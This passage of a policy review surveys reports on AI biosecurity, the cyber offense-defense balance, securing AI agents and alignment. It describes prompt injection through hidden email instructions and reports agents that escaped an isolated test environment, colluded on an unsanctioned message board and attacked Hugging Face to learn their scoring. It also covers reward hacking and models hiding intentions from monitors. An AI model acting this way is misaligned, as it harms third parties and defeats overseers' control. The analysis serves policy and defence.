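Drexel and Withers wanted the government to strengthen gene synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. They also wanted cloud labs to screen their work. An attacker has to make a dangerous design before it can do harm, so these checks are useful whichever AI model the attacker used, if any.

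Of the report's recommendations, screening has gone furthest in policy. The White House had already issued a framework in April 2024, and the National Institutes of Health added requirements for the researchers it funds that October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). On 5 November 2026 the government announced a stricter national policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), which draws on an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but said it was uncertain whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology would get the money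 to carry it out.

The policy still does not cover companies and other buyers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover them. Many others also wanted the change, so it is hard to credit it to Drexel and Withers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

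Drexel and Withers also recommended regular, rigorous tests of foundation models, covering every stage of developing and using a bioweapon. A test that covers only planning could miss a model's ability to help with later stages, and old test results are weak evidence about a new model. Participants in a June 2025 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists complained about outdated research, and one said that research influencing policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

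The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged agencies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models for biological risks. CAISI, the government body that evaluates AI models, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CSIS warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened this testing. The recommendation has therefore become policy in part, and developers still do much of the testing themselves.

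Drexel and Withers argued for investing in AI safety research on the grounds that technical faults could let a model pass dangerous information to the wrong person. They suggested better guardrails for models accessed through the cloud, ways to make a trained model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and more care over training data. Guardrails can also hinder legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it kept those on virology and toxicology. The Belfer Center notes that such safeguards remain mostly voluntary.

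The report also recommended making government spending on biodefence more flexible. COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses that would matter in any large outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so this spending would be useful even if the fears about AI proved wrong.

Licensing was the most tentative proposal. Drexel and Withers asked the government to consider it in the long term, for a narrow set of biological design tools, and only if potentially catastrophic capabilities began to appear. These tools also help scientists develop medicines, and a broad licensing system could slow that work for little benefit. No licensing regime appears to have followed, which is consistent with the report's advice if the dangerous capabilities have not appeared, but confirming that requires testing the tools. CSIS found in 2025 that only a handful of them had any safeguards, and recommended that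 CAISI start testing the most advanced ones.

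## AI, cyberattack and autonomous agents: work of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Withers turned from biology to cyberattack with *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), which he wrote alone. He asked whether frontier AI would change the offense-defense balance in cyberspace, meaning the relative ease of attacking and defending. He began with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where cyberattacks played a fairly modest role although many experts had expected them to be decisive. A sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when an army needs it. AI that did the work quickly would remove that obstacle.

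### Why AI had helped defenders

Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one way in, while a large organisation has to protect every computer, account and program it uses (its attack surface). Most modern software contains more flaws than anyone can find and fix, so defenders deal with the worst ones and hope the rest are hard to exploit.

Automation has made defenders' job easier. Software can watch a whole network at all hours and react before a person has read the first alert. Machine learning can also recognise malicious programs that keep rewriting their own code, which simpler tools miss. Defenders can share what they learn about attacks, whereas attackers usually have to work in secret.

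Withers told Frazier that most of these arguments still apply to frontier AI. He gave more space in the report to the attackers' side because a shift towards attackers would do serious damage to national security, and "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger". He was therefore warning about what could change, not predicting that attackers would win.

### The cost of running the best models

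One of his arguments concerns inference cost, the cost of running a trained AI model. Ordinary security software costs very little to run, so a defender can use it everywhere. The most capable AI models do better when they run for longer, sometimes for hours, which costs more.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 systems. A conventional scanner costs $1 per system, so the company can check them all for $1,000. A frontier AI model finds subtler flaws but costs $5,000 per system, or $5 million for the whole company. An attacker who picks 20 promising systems pays $100,000 to check them with the model and needs a serious flaw in only one. If the company has $500,000 to spend, it can check only 100 of its 1,000 systems with the AI model.

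Falling prices would not necessarily solve the problem. Withers notes that the price of any given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers still launch their best models at tens of dollars per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). In the example, the company could run the same model on all 1,000 systems a year later for $500,000. But if a new model that costs $5,000 per system finds flaws that the old one misses, the attacker has the same advantage as before.

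The example leaves out that defenders benefit when many organisations run the same software, because its maker can pay for one thorough search and send the fix to every customer. The cost argument is therefore strongest for systems that a company has built or configured for itself. It also holds only if extra spending keeps turning up new flaws. Withers expects this because complex software has so many flaws, but in December 2025 he told Frazier that the cost was not yet a big deal.

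He also asked whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find, which researchers could test. If they do, the United States could share its AI security tools at little risk, provided it kept access to the best. If weaker models sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, rivals could build on American tools and find flaws that American defenders had overlooked. For especially powerful tools, Withers suggested a phased release, so that the people who maintain critical software could fix its flaws before everyone else got access to the tools.

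### Attacks without human operators

Security specialists call the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, the cyber kill chain. Computers carry out many of the stages very quickly, but people do most of the planning and preparation. Withers argues that AI able to handle the whole chain would make cyberattacks much more useful in war, because a government could choose a target and strike it soon afterwards. A surprise first strike might become more attractive, and a conflict could escalate before diplomats had time to respond. Defenders would also lose a common way of detecting intruders, which is to spot the communications they often need with operators outside the network today.

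In September 2025 he called an "autonomous hacker" of this kind speculative, because AI agents still lost focus or repeated themselves on long tasks. But he cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, by 2030 AI could do many projects that take human experts weeks or months.

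His caution was outdated within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had broken into a real company without anyone telling them to, though this was far from a military campaign against a power grid.

### Unreliable AI

Withers also thinks that AI's unreliability hurts defenders more than attackers. A criminal can tolerate an attack that usually fails, but a bank cannot use a defence that occasionally shuts down its own payments. Some attackers also care little about damage to bystanders. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, did not use AI, but it spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

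Giving automated defences more authority creates another risk. An attacker might trick a system that isolates suspicious machines into locking out the defenders. Withers adds that staff who depend on automation can lose the skills they will need when it fails.

The argument applies better to some attackers than to others. A gang trying thousands of companies loses little when one attempt fails, but one clumsy action by an AI agent could expose a spy who wants to stay hidden for years.

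### The benchmark evidence

For evidence of progress, Withers relied heavily on capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must find and exploit flaws to uncover hidden data. On one of these, Cybench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 22.5 per cent in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 per cent in February. By May, the Claude 4 models were scoring about 55 per cent. On OpenAI's own tests, its o3 and o4-mini models solved up to 89 per cent of high-school-level challenges (the company's previous best was 49 per cent), 68 per cent of college-level challenges (previously about 21 per cent) and 59 per cent of professional-level challenges (previously 23 per cent).

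These are large gains in a few months, but a puzzle with a known answer is easier than a defended network. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on several exercises that imitated real networks, it solved only one without substantial help, and the company concluded that this did not show significant cyber risk. Withers also found that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using chatbots for research, translation and coding, but the companies watching them had seen no fundamentally new kind of attack. On the defensive side, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found in a 2024 pilot that AI tools for detecting flaws could take a long time to learn to use and add very little.

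Withers did not expect these limits to last. He told Frazier that talk of AI "hitting a wall" did not match the cyber benchmarks he found most convincing, and that he expected models to keep improving quickly for at least months and perhaps years.

### Phishing and the race to install updates

In the same interview, Withers said phishing was the one kind of attack that AI had already transformed. Phishing messages trick people into giving away money or access, and AI has made it easy to write convincing ones in any language. He thought, for example, that the number of fairly good phishing emails reaching a Japanese business had probably risen at least tenfold.

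He thought that two-factor authentication and checks that an email comes from the address shown might matter as much as AI defences, or more. A good enough fake will read just like a genuine message, so a filter that judges the text will eventually fail, but a computer can still check who sent it.

Withers also expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, which has already fallen from months to weeks, and sometimes to days. He described a scenario from the researcher Timothée Chauvin in which an AI model watches public software updates, works out which ones fix security flaws and attacks users who have not installed them. In late 2025 he thought models could do this only for the simplest flaws.

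Users who install updates promptly are usually safe as long as attackers need days to exploit the flaws those updates fix. If attackers need only hours, companies will have to install updates with less testing, which raises the risk of a faulty one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and many other businesses at once.

### What he recommended

Much of Withers's advice in *Tipping the Scales* would make sense even if AI stopped improving. In 2007 MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software flaw that developers should easily catch. Most of them still appear on its list of stubborn weaknesses. Withers wanted the government to buy more secure software and hold suppliers more accountable for failures. He also wanted it to fund research that helps defenders in particular, such as using AI to prove mathematically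 that a program lacks certain flaws or to rewrite old code in safer programming languages.

He asked Congress to establish CAISI permanently in law with stable funding, and to give a government body the power to test frontier models or compel others to test them. AI companies' cooperation was voluntary, and competition gave them reasons to hurry. METR, for example, had only six days to examine OpenAI's o1-preview model in 2024, and its results were still improving when time ran out.

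Withers thought officials learned little from testing models with multiple-choice questions about hacking, and that useful tests would compare a model's performance and cost with those of human experts and existing tools. In the interview he added that even an occasional or expensive success is a useful warning, because cheap and open models can usually do the same within a year or two.

He proposed a cautious federal liability framework that would make clear when the developer of a frontier model was responsible for a cyberattack. It would set a high bar for liability, cover only large-scale harm to uninvolved people, and take account of what attackers could already do with other tools. The proposal is slightly at odds with his sympathy, ten weeks later, for the view that federal regulation might be premature, but the two are compatible if Congress first gives the government power to test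 models and leaves detailed restrictions until the results justify them.

He also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose enforcement budget was smaller than the value of some individual shipments of advanced chips. Controls that make computing power more expensive for China will matter more if running AI becomes a major expense. Finally, he proposed better security at AI companies, whose models are attractive to thieves, and international norms on who is responsible when an automated attack causes harm.

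### Lohn's analysis and the attacks of 2026

Andrew Lohn of CSET, who gave Withers comments on his report, took a broader approach to the same question. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025), he collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. He considered how each might change at different levels of AI progress and identified 44 likely effects. He concluded that cyberspace is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

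Withers's main arguments all have counterparts in Lohn's lists. The attackers' advantages include the freedom to choose a target and the defenders' greater need for reliability. The defenders' advantages include the time an attack takes, which automation would reduce. But Lohn also lists advantages that Withers says less about, such as defenders' control over the design of their own networks and their ability to recover from an attack. Lohn calls his individual assessments preliminary, and Withers accepts that the balance will vary from tool to tool, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. Withers's report is more useful for deciding what to monitor, while Lohn's is a good check against assuming that a few mechanisms explain the whole balance.

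On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

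This fits what Withers told Frazier, that the quantity of attacks mattered more for now than their novelty, and it supports his emphasis on basic security. It offers little support for the inference-cost argument, because these attackers got results from cheap models and did not need to outspend anyone on the best ones. A rise in attacks also does not show that the overall balance has shifted, since it leaves out the attacks that AI helped defenders stop. Lohn's point about variety seems right here. A bank with a round-the-clock security team may cope well with faster versions of familiar attacks, while a small firm that takes weeks to install updates may not.

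### Preparing for an AI emergency

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, Egan and colleagues asked how the government could prepare for such dangers without burdening the whole industry. Writing for an administration that wanted to speed up AI, they warned that a disaster could slow AI down, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power for decades.

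Egan and colleagues wanted the government to know what new models can do, change policy quickly and respond well when something goes wrong. They recommended that CAISI lead work on AI risks across government, that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and that officials plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. They also recommended regular emergency exercises with companies and a formal review after each serious incident, and suggested working with adversaries on how to respond to an AI incident in real time.

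A contingency plan shortens the delay once officials agree that a danger is real, but they may still disagree about whether it is. Egan and colleagues accepted that waiting for full evidence could mean waiting for a disaster, but early rules would have to rely on projections.

### Securing AI agents

In March 2026 Withers and two colleagues advised CAISI on AI agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) argued that security was replacing capability as the main barrier to using agents. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code and repair them, but an agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so it's much harder to find the cause of a failure or be sure that retraining has fixed it.

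An agent also reads material from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to read and reply to an email from Bob. The email contains hidden instructions to send the reply to someone else and include the user's calendar.

One defence is to lock the agent's plan before it reads anything untrustworthy. That stops the email from adding new steps, but the agent still has to get Bob's address from the email, so the attacker can supply a false one. A check written in ordinary code could then allow replies only to approved contacts. This works well for an address, which is either on the list or not, but helps much less when the hidden text makes an agent write a misleading summary, because no simple rule can recognise that.

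Training models to resist manipulation also helps, but Hayum and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted their methods beat 12 defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The submission therefore recommends several layers of protection, with tight limits on what each agent can access. Human approval is one layer, but it provides only "an illusion of oversight" if an agent takes 50 actions and shows a person three of them.

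Groups of agents bring further problems, because one agent's output can become another's instructions. Hayum and colleagues describe an experiment in which one compromised agent spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of a million agents in about 30 rounds of conversation. They note that real networks are less uniform.

Hayum and colleagues wanted CAISI to help develop a way for agents to prove who built them and which model they run, much as websites prove their identity to a browser. A company could then refuse to deal with unknown agents. But someone running an open model on their own computer could misrepresent it, so the scheme would be better at identifying legitimate agents than at catching hostile ones. They also recommended research into "cyberautonomy", agents' ability to keep operating with no human in charge, and into agents that secretly cooperate.

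The OpenAI incident four months later made the last concern look well founded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### When AI pursues the wrong goal

An agent can also cause harm when no outsider has tampered with it. Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu examined this problem in *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that has learned the wrong goal may become more dangerous as its abilities improve, whereas one that is merely bad at its job should get better.

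In one of their examples, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the arm was holding the object. Training by reward can encourage this sort of cheating, and developers increasingly use such training to improve frontier models.

Testing may not reveal the problem. On some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Withers, Kim and Chiu accept that many of the experiments are contrived and that misbehaviour in actual use has been milder, but they argue that a failure in an artificial test still weakens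 any assurance a developer can give.

They think military and intelligence work may make misalignment more likely. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence agency may need a system that withholds information or deceives an enemy, but only when authorized. War also produces unfamiliar situations, in which a model is more likely to act on a wrongly learned goal.

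They also warn government buyers about rejecting every model whose written reasoning shows an intention to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and such intentions sometimes appear there. Rejecting all of these models would give developers an incentive to train models to hide their intentions, and agencies would then be buying models that looked safer but were harder to monitor.

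The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had the kind of motive the paper describes. According to METR, they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

Withers has since written two related commentaries, *Will AI Go Rogue?* and *AI & Tech Brief: The power of Mythos*, the latter about Anthropic's model. His CNAS page lists both. In autumn 2026, CNAS also published *Sovereign Agents*, a report on how people could irreversibly lose control of AI agents.
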